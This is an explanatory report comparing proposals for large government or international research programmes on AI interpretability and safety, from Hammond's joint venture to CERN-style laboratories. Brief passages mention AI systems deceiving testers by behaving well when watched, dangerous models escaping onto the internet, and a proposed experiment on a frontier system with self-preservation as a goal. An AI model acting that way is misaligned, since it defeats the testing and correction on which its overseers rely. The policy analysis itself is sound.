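# Manhattan Project-style research programmes for interpretable and trustworthy AI: the proposals and their feasibility

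## What would a "Manhattan Project" for understanding AI be?

A "Manhattan Project" for understanding AI would be a research effort on a wartime scale, probably led by a government, to learn how the most capable AI systems work inside and make them safe to rely on. Several writers called for one in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The name comes from the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Using it implies that ignorance about AI systems is dangerous enough to justify emergency measures, and that money and organisation can overcome that ignorance. Whether these claims hold depends on what people do not know about these systems.

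### Why a trained model is opaque

An ordinary program follows rules that programmers wrote. If an online shop adds a delivery charge to orders under $20, an engineer can find the line of code that contains this rule, read it and change it. The developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead choose an architecture, training data and a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps that gradually improve the model's performance on the training task. The trained model produces all its output by calculating with these weights. The developers can read every weight, but they can learn almost nothing from a single one about why the model behaves as it does.

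Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for training, but they don't plan everything that results. People who disagree with Amodei about whether companies should build these systems at all describe them in much the same way. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI risk since 2001, calls the models "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that developers nudge until they start working.

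Interpretability is research that explains what a model does by studying its internal computation, in terms a person can check. Amodei gives the example of a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model stored the whole question with its answer or worked through an intermediate step. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation and found that a pattern of internal activity that stands for Dallas activates one that stands for Texas, which combines with the pattern for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers can also strengthen or weaken such a pattern to see what changes. When Anthropic amplified the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. These findings still explain only fragments of what a model does. When Amodei wrote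 his essay, he reported that some 30 million patterns had been identified in one mid-sized model, and he guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

This term is easy to confuse with alignment and trustworthiness. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not test. Trustworthiness here means that people have evidence that justifies relying on the system for a given purpose. Even a perfectly aligned system would not be trustworthy in this sense if nobody had good grounds for believing it was aligned.

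Suppose a bank trains a model to judge loan applications, and the model scores well on ten thousand old cases whose outcomes the bank knows. The model may have learned to weigh income against debt, or it may have learned to favour applicants who filled in the long application form, because in the bank's records they happened to repay more often than those who filled in the short one. The two rules give nearly the same answers on the old cases, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned. If the bank then abolishes the short form, a model that learned the second rule will start approving almost everybody. Testing the model on another ten thousand cases from the same records would not expose the fault. A tester who suspected the forms could check for it, but an account of the model's internal computation might reveal the rule even to someone who had no such suspicion.

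Behaviour is even weaker evidence when the suspected fault is deceit, because a deceptive system would behave well when it was being tested. Amodei compares testing for deceit from the outside to asking a man whether he is a terrorist, which may reveal something but is not very reliable.

Experience can also give people reason to trust a system they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen it help patients. The case for interpretability is strongest for systems that constantly meet new situations, that change with every release, or whose failures would be too harmful to learn from.

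### The wartime project

The original Manhattan Project dates back to August 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on it. Two years of modest government research followed. In August 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to manage the work, and in September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in command. Roosevelt gave his final approval that December. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. A civilian commission took over the organisation in January 1947.

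The goal was to build a bomb in time to use it in the war. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes Groves as making every decision with that goal in mind. Within two days of his appointment, he moved to secure a production site in Tennessee that his cautious predecessor had hesitated to buy. He also obtained a higher priority for scarce materials. When he needed the chemical firm DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant, he appealed to its managers' patriotism. They took the job, although they told him they thought success by 1945 was unlikely.

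The Manhattan Project was centrally run, but it pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which a reactor would have to produce. The planners had three possible methods for separating the uranium and one for producing plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review in May 1942 found no front runner and recommended pushing all four towards full production at once. In November the leadership dropped the centrifuge, a uranium method whose parts kept breaking, and took the other three straight to full scale without pilot plants. Both remaining uranium methods then ran into serious trouble. According to Gosling, Groves responded by using the output of one plant as raw material for the other, and in 1944 he added a further method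 that the Navy had developed on its own.

All this happened in secret, and historians disagree about how much the secrecy helped. Gosling calls it a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. The historian Alex Wellerstein is much more critical. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) points out that secrecy kept Congress out, and so hid a fivefold cost overrun, from an estimated $400 million to about $2 billion. It also hid a change of purpose. The scientists had started the work because they feared a German bomb and wanted to deter its use. Germany never mounted a serious production effort, but the work continued with Japan as the target. The secrecy also failed to keep Soviet spies out of the project.

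Wellerstein also points out that the project was largely an industrial effort, though it is popularly seen as a triumph of pure science. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Around 80 per cent of the money went to the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, and 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists designed the bomb.

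### What the proposals borrow

People who call for "a new Manhattan Project" rarely have this history in mind. Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, used a daily news alert to track the phrase and found it applied to causes from bird flu to fertiliser. He thinks the callers seem to mean that someone should gather all the experts, give them nearly unlimited money to follow every lead, and expect results in three to five years. He objects that the real project was a gamble with long odds, which people forget because it succeeded.

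The Manhattan Project analogy can suggest five features for an AI programme. The most obvious is scale, which would mean spending well beyond what companies and universities now put into understanding AI.

The Manhattan Project also had a single goal, and the comparison fits badly here because everyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded, while no similar event would show that AI had been understood. A programme would have to replace "understanding AI" with a goal that an outsider could check. Amodei's target for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, partly meets this need, but it leaves open what counts as a problem and how anyone would count the problems that the method missed.

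Central direction means one office decides which lines of research continue and which stop. The wartime project shows that such an office can back several rival methods until it knows which will work.

Urgency here means a deadline set from outside the laboratory. In 1942 it came from the war and the fear of a German bomb. For AI, it comes from systems becoming more capable whether or not anyone understands them.

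The last feature is the power to bring in people and firms. Groves needed DuPont for its engineers and factories. An AI programme would need the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, for similar reasons, and also because they hold the models' weights. Researchers without internal access, meaning permission to read and alter a model's weights and intermediate computation, can only send the model questions and study its replies.

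A crash programme is a research effort with very large funding, one stated goal, central direction and a short deadline. A government could fund one without having the power to draw in people and firms.

Few writers adopt all five features. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas discuss a state project to build advanced AI and name only two essential similarities, "massive funding and strategic urgency". They think such a project could do without a remote laboratory, spread its work over many places and even run through covert support for private companies. Samuel Hammond's plan in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, comes much closer to the full set, since it would compel the leading companies to join a venture under government officials.

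Amodei shares this urgency but does not call for a centrally directed crash programme. He describes a race between interpretability and the growth of AI. He asks companies, universities and independent researchers to put more into interpretability research voluntarily, with light disclosure rules from governments. Anyone proposing a Manhattan Project therefore has to explain what central direction would add to such voluntary efforts.

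Secrecy is missing from the list because it fits poorly with the programme's purpose. A government can use a weapon while keeping it secret, but evidence that an AI system deserves trust has to persuade people outside the programme, so they must be able to scrutinise at least the methods and findings. Some secrecy may still be necessary, for instance to protect the weights from theft, and Hammond's plan reserves part of its facilities for top-secret work. But a public programme would have to defend its budget and failures openly, which Groves never had to do.

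### Two projects under one name

The same phrase is also used for a different undertaking, a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else does. Levin and Maas, who analyse when states might start such a project, define AGI as broad and flexible AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Others have since recommended such a project, including a US congressional commission, which in 2024 called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The US Department of Energy has also used the phrase, in a social media post about winning the AI race that drew a hostile reply in Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*.

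The best-known objection to this second kind of project comes from a paper by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks. They argue that a push for a superweapon invites hostile countermeasures from rivals, and so undermines the stability it was supposed to secure (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Rivals would have much less to fear from a project that only studied existing models and published its methods. The objection would still partly apply if the project also trained new and stronger models in secret, because a foreign government could not easily tell which kind of project it was.

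The idea of a Manhattan Project for safe AI predates the current generation of models. In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris said the world needed "something like a Manhattan Project on the topic of artificial intelligence". He thought AI would inevitably be built, and wanted the project to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI "in a way that is aligned with our interests". The talk is an early statement of the first use, although Harris called for work on alignment and international competition rather than interpretability, and did not mention looking inside AI systems. He proposed no design, budget or institution, and admitted that he had no solution to offer. Three months later Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body for good practice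 in the industry, and a commentary from York University asked whether this was the answer he had hoped for. The Partnership, as a voluntary platform run by companies, has hardly any of the five features.

The phrase returned in May 2023, in several places within two weeks. On 6 May the British writer Ian Leslie published *Better Call Geoff* (2023), subtitled "Why We Need a Manhattan Project For AI Safety". He was responding to the departure from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, who wanted to speak about the risk of machines taking control. Hammond's case appeared days later as Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. On 18 May, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would have the urgency of the original but aim to solve the technical problem of building safe AI instead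 of producing a weapon. The idea has also circulated as a scenario. The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines that leading scientists recognise the danger only when AGI is months or a few years away, and that an emergency project follows. The post explicitly does not argue that this is likely or desirable.

Hammond admits that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché that seldom deserves its hype, but claims AI is an exception because uncontrolled AI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Ten years earlier, Wellerstein had set almost the same test, arguing that only a threat on the scale of the feared Nazi bomb could justify repeating the Manhattan Project, with all its faults. That fear was reasonable in 1942 but turned out to be mistaken, so the test cannot require certainty about the danger. It does require that the project serve the purpose that justified it. On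 this point, the two uses of the phrase are harder to separate than they look. Hammond says he chose the analogy because the wartime scientists set out to master the bomb rather than slow it down. For the same reason, he wants the government to train models far more powerful than any company would find economical, so that researchers can study their dangers early.

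## Which crash programmes have been proposed?

Samuel Hammond's plan, written in May 2023, is the most detailed proposal for a crash programme on AI safety and the only one of the main proposals that would force companies to take part. Over the previous two years, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, had brought forward their date for a "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks, from about 2040 to 2026. Hammond concluded that the US government had no time for its usual consultations between agencies. In his Politico essay, he conceded that alignment might never be solvable, as some experts fear, but argued that funding research on a sufficient scale may be the most important thing the government can do about AI.

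### Hammond's joint venture

The Foundation for American Innovation published the full plan, in which Hammond gives the project five functions:

- Officials would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would reveal their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules, in the hope of ending the race between them.
- With the companies' help, the government would build its own data centres and cut them off from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet.
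- The companies would have to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside these secure facilities.
- Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the internal workings of large models such as GPT-4.
- Public agencies would get a cloud service for training their own models, which would keep government data private and act as a hedge against corporate power.

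Officials from the Department of Energy, or from another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would run this compulsory venture.

Their first task would be to decide which research the venture should control. Hammond suggests three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Work in the green tier, which includes almost every commercial product, uses or extends existing models at low risk and could continue as before. The orange tier begins with models slightly more powerful than GPT-4. Their developers would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. Training runs in the red tier would be so large that the government would allow them only inside its own secure data centres. Companies would run their own red projects there under official supervision, and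 also follow a shared plan for building the most powerful models yet.

The amount of compute could serve as a rough guide to a training run's tier, because officials can check it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But training methods improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a company can build a red-tier model with half the threshold amount, and officials have to lower the threshold. Hammond expects such adjustments. He would also require every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture, to disclose orange and red research. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so the orange tier as he defined it would now cover ordinary product releases.

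One argument for government data centres is the danger of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks makes theft harder but doesn't protect against components that were compromised before delivery. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a national effort to build the most powerful systems, warns that a project relying on today's suppliers could bring components sabotaged by China into its data centres. Moving production of these components to the United States would take years.

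Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Energy, partly supports Hammond's choice of that department. The wartime model fits AI badly, according to Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, because private companies own the technology and pay for its development. But he thinks the department has much of what a joint programme would need. Private contractors run its 17 national laboratories, three of which have built some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its staff have protected nuclear secrets for almost 80 years. The laboratory in Idaho already helps competing designers of nuclear reactors while keeping each one's secrets from the others, which is roughly what Hammond's venture would have to do for AI companies. Hardware is a weak point because, Poneman notes, the department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in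 six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD have promised new AI chips every year.

### Interpretability as a jobs programme

Most of Hammond's data centres would not be top secret and would serve mainly as a "jobs program" for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computation piece by piece. He describes the basic work as very labour-intensive. He sees a market failure that public money could correct, because few researchers have unrestricted access to large models and even fewer have the compute for extensive tests.

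Hammond illustrates the difficulty with a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron, or small unit of the network, in the much older and smaller GPT-2. Of the 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 received an explanation that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what the neuron did, and most of those were not very interesting. The more interesting neurons tended to have several unrelated functions, so no single explanation fitted them. The method also relied on a stronger model to explain a weaker one, and Hammond objects that developers cannot wait for GPT-8 to exist before releasing GPT-6.

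This describes the field as it stood in 2023. The patterns in the "Austin" example are not single neurons, and researchers find them with automated methods. Hammond's point about incentives may have held up better than his point about labour. He argues that companies will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that perform worse but are easier to interpret. A public programme could pay for such models because it would not have to sell them.

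Hammond says little about who would choose the projects, but he wants existing alignment groups, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, to have a large say in the priorities or even run the research. The money could go to competitions, to projects in the style of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or to temporary organisations that each work on one tractable problem. He doesn't say how many researchers would take part.

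### Training models that nobody would buy

Hammond wants the government to train models more powerful than the market would pay for, including some that officials have reason to think are dangerous, to get early warning of what future commercial models could do. Companies train the models they expect to sell, and as computing gets cheaper, a model that costs too much today becomes an ordinary product a few years later. If the government paid the higher price now, researchers could study such a model in isolation and learn what it can do years before anyone sold one. Hammond also wants researchers to deliberately train some models to behave badly, along lines proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hammond considers this too risky for a private company.

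Hammond supports the idea by comparing costs. The highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, or 120 times as much. He calls $24 billion "pocket change" for a government that lost about six times that sum to unemployment fraud during the pandemic. But he thinks several billion dollars would be enough to train models well ahead of the market.

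That calculation worked only as long as companies spent far less than a government could. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, the technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt puts spending on model training in 2024 at $200 billion. He gives no source, and the figure may well include much besides training. But if even a tenth of it is right, the industry spent several times Hammond's budget that year. A government with several billion dollars would be following the companies instead of looking years ahead of them. To get ahead again, it would need to spend far more or make the companies carry out their largest training runs in its data centres.

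Hammond admits that the project might leap straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but he would rather discover this under controlled conditions. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, he argues, either everyone is doomed anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI research down. His argument omits the possibility that alignment is hard but solvable with more time. In that case, training a much stronger model early could leave researchers without the time they need, because the model might escape or the companies in the venture would learn how to build the next one.

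### Larger efforts with other designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner also called for a far larger effort in 2023, but he had different research in mind. He estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, compared with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. OpenAI's team for aligning systems more capable than people had about seven members, in a company of some 400. He was just as worried about the quality of the work, because he thought hardly any of it included a plan that could solve the main problem within five years.

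Aschenbrenner saw supervision as the main problem. Companies train models such as ChatGPT partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. He imagined a future model that helps run a business and proposes a long series of actions and a lot of computer code. The owner wants to know whether any of it would break the law. If the plan is too complicated for any human to follow, nobody can rate it reliably, and training on such ratings will not make the model law-abiding.

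He wanted the best machine-learning researchers in the world to work on billion-dollar projects as ambitious as the moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. He did not say who should direct the projects, but he also cited the team that built GPT-4 as an example to follow, so a company could presumably run one.

Aschenbrenner was glad that people worked on mechanistic interpretability but doubted that it would help in time. He compared it to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing fundamental physics with particle colliders two hours before somebody switches the reactor on. He and Hammond agreed that the effort was much too small but disagreed about how to spend more money. Hammond wanted to fill data centres with people working on interpretability.

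Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could solve alignment. He said their slow progress was almost no evidence against this, because the same people and money could not have built GPT-4 either. This is a fair answer to people who think slow progress shows the problem is hopeless, but it doesn't show that a solution exists. He was optimistic because alignment had become an experimental science, in which researchers could test ideas on real models, such as a method for detecting without human supervision whether a model is being honest. Later, in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*), he turned from recommending an alignment effort to predicting a state project to build AGI. He expects this project to follow once most leading scientists believe that AGI is close, as the Manhattan Project followed once most physicists believed that the bomb was possible.

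The "San Francisco Project", proposed in Salon, was to be international and even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. Its author, a sociologist who studies technological change, thought a pause in AI development politically impossible and wanted governments to fund safety research on a massive scale instead. The proposal leaves open how centralised the work should be. Governments could put the researchers and their computers in one isolated facility, give large grants to groups of university laboratories, or offer prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The prize would require much less organisation, but there is no agreed test that judges could use to recognise a complete solution.

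Donald Byrd of Indiana University gives the most specific staffing figures. In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) recommends a crash project employing many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which employed 40,500 people at its peak, excluding construction workers. He also cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Byrd roughly estimates that the world had about 500 AI safety researchers and between 50,000 and 100,000 other AI researchers. If staff numbers followed budgets, a one-third share would mean 25,000 to 50,000 safety researchers, at least fifty times as many as he estimated, though that many suitable people may not exist.

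Byrd would begin with a small team, including philosophers, to clarify what needs doing before the project grows rapidly. He sees some truth in Kaushik and Korda's objection that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Starting small is a sensible answer, but it means the project would begin without the defined goal that a crash programme needs. Byrd's list of possible goals is broad. In the near term he would prioritise making models reliable and explainable, which he thinks may require a completely different architecture from today's neural networks. On a longer timescale he would pursue alignment, better watermarks for AI-generated material and better detection of deepfakes, though the last two have little to do with understanding a model's computation.

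Byrd wants the project under international control, for example through the network of AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. He considers the American institute unsuitable because it belongs to one country and its parent body, NIST, mainly sets standards. Hammond had named the same agency as a possible host. In a table that he warns readers not to take too seriously, Byrd rates the protection a crash project would offer against most of the threats he lists as "limited" or "maybe". He puts more trust in warning the public.

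Rosenblatt published his plan as Donald Trump was returning to office, in response to the congressional commission that had called for a race to AGI. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategy, and Rosenblatt doesn't name a sum either. He asks for "massively increased funding" for unconventional approaches to alignment that other funders neglect, and wants many of them pursued at once to raise the chance of a breakthrough. He argues that an AI system outside human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would.

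The wartime project also backed rival methods, but Groves could compare them by how much bomb material each produced. Rosenblatt offers no similar way to decide which approaches to alignment are working and which to drop.

Rosenblatt also wants the project to advance capability. He claims that the best alignment research makes systems more capable because it makes them safer and more reliable. Training on human ratings offers some support for this, since it made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. But companies already have a commercial reason to fund research of that kind. The case for public money is strongest for research that makes a system easier to understand or control without making it more profitable, and he does not say how much of the budget should go to it.

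### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals have mostly moved away from a crash programme for understanding AI, and some use the space race or the bomb as a model for other goals. An article in Lawfare calls the Manhattan Project too narrow a template and recommends the Apollo programme instead, but still with the goal of American leadership in AGI. A news report quoted by CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* likened the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, to both programmes. Federal commitments to the mission have since passed $5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission*. That is about the sum Hammond had in mind for training models, but the mission uses AI to study cancer, computer chips and other subjects rather than studying AI itself. The "Super Intelligence Force"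 that Trump announced in October 2026 will coordinate policy and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Other proposals also focus on safety but lack a short deadline or central direction. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a permanent institution that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives soon or much later. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a private initiative of 2026, seeks founders who will each take on an unsolved safety problem that "no one owns".

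A plan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is closer to Hammond's idea of drawing on the companies' own resources. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government define in advance the thresholds at which AI systems that do AI research would pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The programme would not need a new laboratory, since the companies already have the staff, chips and models.

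Fist and Khan want policies that have few downsides if the danger never comes, and they are unsure whether even this one would do more good than harm. People who favour a crash programme would spend a great deal now because they assume the research takes years. If they are right, effort that starts only when a company crosses a threshold would come too late. The analogy itself also continues to attract scepticism, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

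### Should the project train frontier models?

The table compares the five proposals that come closest to a crash programme for safe or understandable AI.

| Proposal | Who directs it | Money | People | Research | Must companies take part? | Does it advance capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | US officials, in a joint venture with the companies | Several billion dollars for training models | No figure | Interpretability, alignment, dangerous models in isolation | Yes | Yes, beyond what the market would pay for |
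| Salon, 2023 | Governments, internationally; structure left open | No total; perhaps a $1 billion prize | No figure | Technical problems of building safe AI | No | No, safety and alignment only |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 | Left open | Billions of dollars | No figure; the best researchers in machine learning | Alignment of systems that people cannot supervise | No | Not discussed |
| Byrd, 2024 | An international body | No total; cites a call for one third of AI research budgets | Thousands to tens of thousands | Reliable and explainable models, alignment, watermarks, deepfake detection | No | Perhaps one frontier system, as an isolated experiment |
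| Rosenblatt, about 2025 | The US government, with private partners | "Massively increased", no sum | No figure | Many neglected approaches to alignment | No | Yes, alongside alignment |

The sharpest conflict is between Hammond and Salon. Hammond considers training stronger models essential, while Salon's San Francisco Project would have to avoid advancing capability or it would add to the danger it was meant to reduce. Their disagreement depends on whether the faults of powerful models already show up in weaker ones. If they do, researchers can look for them in existing models, as Aschenbrenner recommended, but this research will miss any faults that appear only in stronger models. The Salon article itself gives a reason to fear such faults, since it argues that goals that look good in the laboratory may fail once a superintelligence acts on them in the real world.

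Byrd suggests building one frontier system with self-preservation among its goals, isolating it from other computers and then trying to destroy it, to see whether it would act against human interests. The experiment could show how dangerous such a goal is in a capable system. It would show much less about whether ordinary training produces the goal, because the designers would have put it there.

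A project that trains no frontier models has to study models trained by others. Salon's isolated facility would have researchers and computers, but companies would still own the strongest models, and the article doesn't explain how the project would get access to them. Hammond's plan would provide access through its testbeds for outside scientists, which don't depend on his red-tier training runs. A government could fund a large interpretability programme and make companies open their existing models to researchers, without training anything stronger itself. It would lose the early warning Hammond hoped for, but several billion dollars would no longer buy much early warning, given how much companies now spend.

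## What are the proposals for an international laboratory, shared tools or targeted funding?

A government can fund a lot of interpretability research without taking control of it. Some writers want several countries to share a laboratory. Others want a public service that lets researchers experiment on large models, or want governments to change what they fund and buy. Under all of these proposals, scientists and companies would make some decisions that Hammond would give to officials.

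### A laboratory shared between countries

The usual model for an international AI laboratory is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments after the Second World War for a joint laboratory to help rebuild the continent's science, and the governments founded CERN in 1954. No European country alone could have matched the American or Soviet effort. A group of countries is pooling resources in the same way to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France.

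In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues applied the model to AI safety. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, others at universities. They cite Hammond's Politico essay as an earlier call for research on this scale. Their "AI Safety Project" would recruit leading experts in AI and related fields, and would have its own engineers and a large amount of compute. It would negotiate access to advanced models with the companies that own them. Its researchers would work on making systems reliable and harder to misuse, so interpretability would be only one part of the programme.

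The economic argument for sharing the cost is that safety research is a public good. If one company spends $10 million on a way to detect a dangerous fault and publishes it, its competitors can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Ho and colleagues also expect a prestigious institution to attract scientists who would otherwise not work on safety. They think the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start the institution, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks. Membership, they think, should widen later. They give no figures for budget, staff or compute.

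Ho and colleagues see two main difficulties. The first is that the new laboratory might draw safety researchers out of the companies, where they can watch new models being built and influence how colleagues build them. A laboratory that hired 100 people would have taken a third of all full-time safety researchers in 2023, by Aschenbrenner's count. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the Project or advise it.

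Giving researchers access to the models is the harder problem. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. Companies would risk their most valuable property, and dangerous technology could spread to people who would misuse it. The Project could restrict its membership, limit what each researcher sees and review results before publication, although too much secrecy would prevent other scientists from checking the work.

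Ho and colleagues add that some research can avoid the worst of this problem. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often requires only the ability to send it questions. Mechanistic interpretability requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models. If so, companies could lend the Project models that are a year or two old, whose theft would harm them much less. Older models would probably be enough for developing methods, but studying them would not show whether the newest model is safe, and a method that works on an old model may fail on its successor.

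### What "CERN for AI" has come to mean

The phrase "CERN for AI" has become popular since then, mostly for other projects. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes that it may refer to training frontier models, to socially useful applications or to basic research, including research on safety. It is also unclear whether those who use it want one building, a network or just a common fund.

In Europe, the comparison with CERN has become part of industrial policy. The President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised an AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she also compared a plan to build very large data centres to CERN, Swissinfo reported. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* contrasts such initiatives with CERN itself, which is based on a binding treaty between governments. According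 to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), AI professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens also want a single research centre with long-term public funding, and they argue for it mainly on grounds of European sovereignty.

Trustworthy AI has a larger place in the plan of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which proposes an institution with trustworthy AI as its core mission and several lines of research pursued at once. But the think tank's *CERN for AI* also presents the institution as a way to compete in the market for large general-purpose models. The plan asks for €35 billion over three years, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and justifies the sum by the need for competitive compute. To keep up with the leading companies by 2026, the institution would probably have needed some 200,000 of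 Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to the think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. As a new frontier developer with a safety mission, the institution would have its own models to study and would not need to negotiate access, but it would also add another competitor to the race that Ho and colleagues' Project was meant to make safer.

Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* in December 2024 that the biggest obstacle to the idea was the lack of a detailed proposal that dealt with feasibility and the incentives of companies and states. His own version would develop AI as well as study its safety. Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have since tried to supply some of the detail with a design for a joint international laboratory, which PYMNTS described in October 2025. The design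 is meant for a world in which governments are willing to attempt ambitious coordination.

Some company leaders say they would welcome scientific cooperation under certain conditions. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other big companies agreed to one. He replied "I think so", which doesn't commit him to anything unless his competitors also agree, and added that he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating as AGI came near.

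*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum post, argues that governments should not spend their effort on a laboratory. It says that a public laboratory training its own models, the version that seems politically realistic, would remain well behind the leading companies and do little for safety. Merging those companies into one project during a pause would do much more, but the author doesn't expect their chief executives to accept it. The author thinks safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and would prefer a treaty that forbids the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

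This is a good argument against a laboratory that replaces regulation, but a weaker one against a laboratory that supplies regulators with methods. Inspectors can check compliance with a ban on systems that have certain hacking skills by testing for those skills. They could not check compliance with a ban on deceptive systems in the same way, so somebody would first have to invent a better method.

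In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more hopeful about joint research. They think it might succeed even if China and the United States agree on nothing else, because neither country would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligent system. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as a first step.

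Their example also shows that sharing doesn't require a joint laboratory, since the Americans had developed the locks themselves. A national programme that published its methods could provide much of the same benefit. But if the best safety methods also make models more capable, as Rosenblatt claims, publishing them would help rivals build stronger systems.

The laboratory would have far less power over outsiders than a centrally directed national programme. Its director could choose between lines of research and stop the ones that failed, but could not order a company to hand over a model or work on a particular problem. The member governments would also have to agree on the budget and the rules for access before much research could begin, whereas Groves bought the Manhattan Project's site in Tennessee within days.

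### Experiments on a model that somebody else runs

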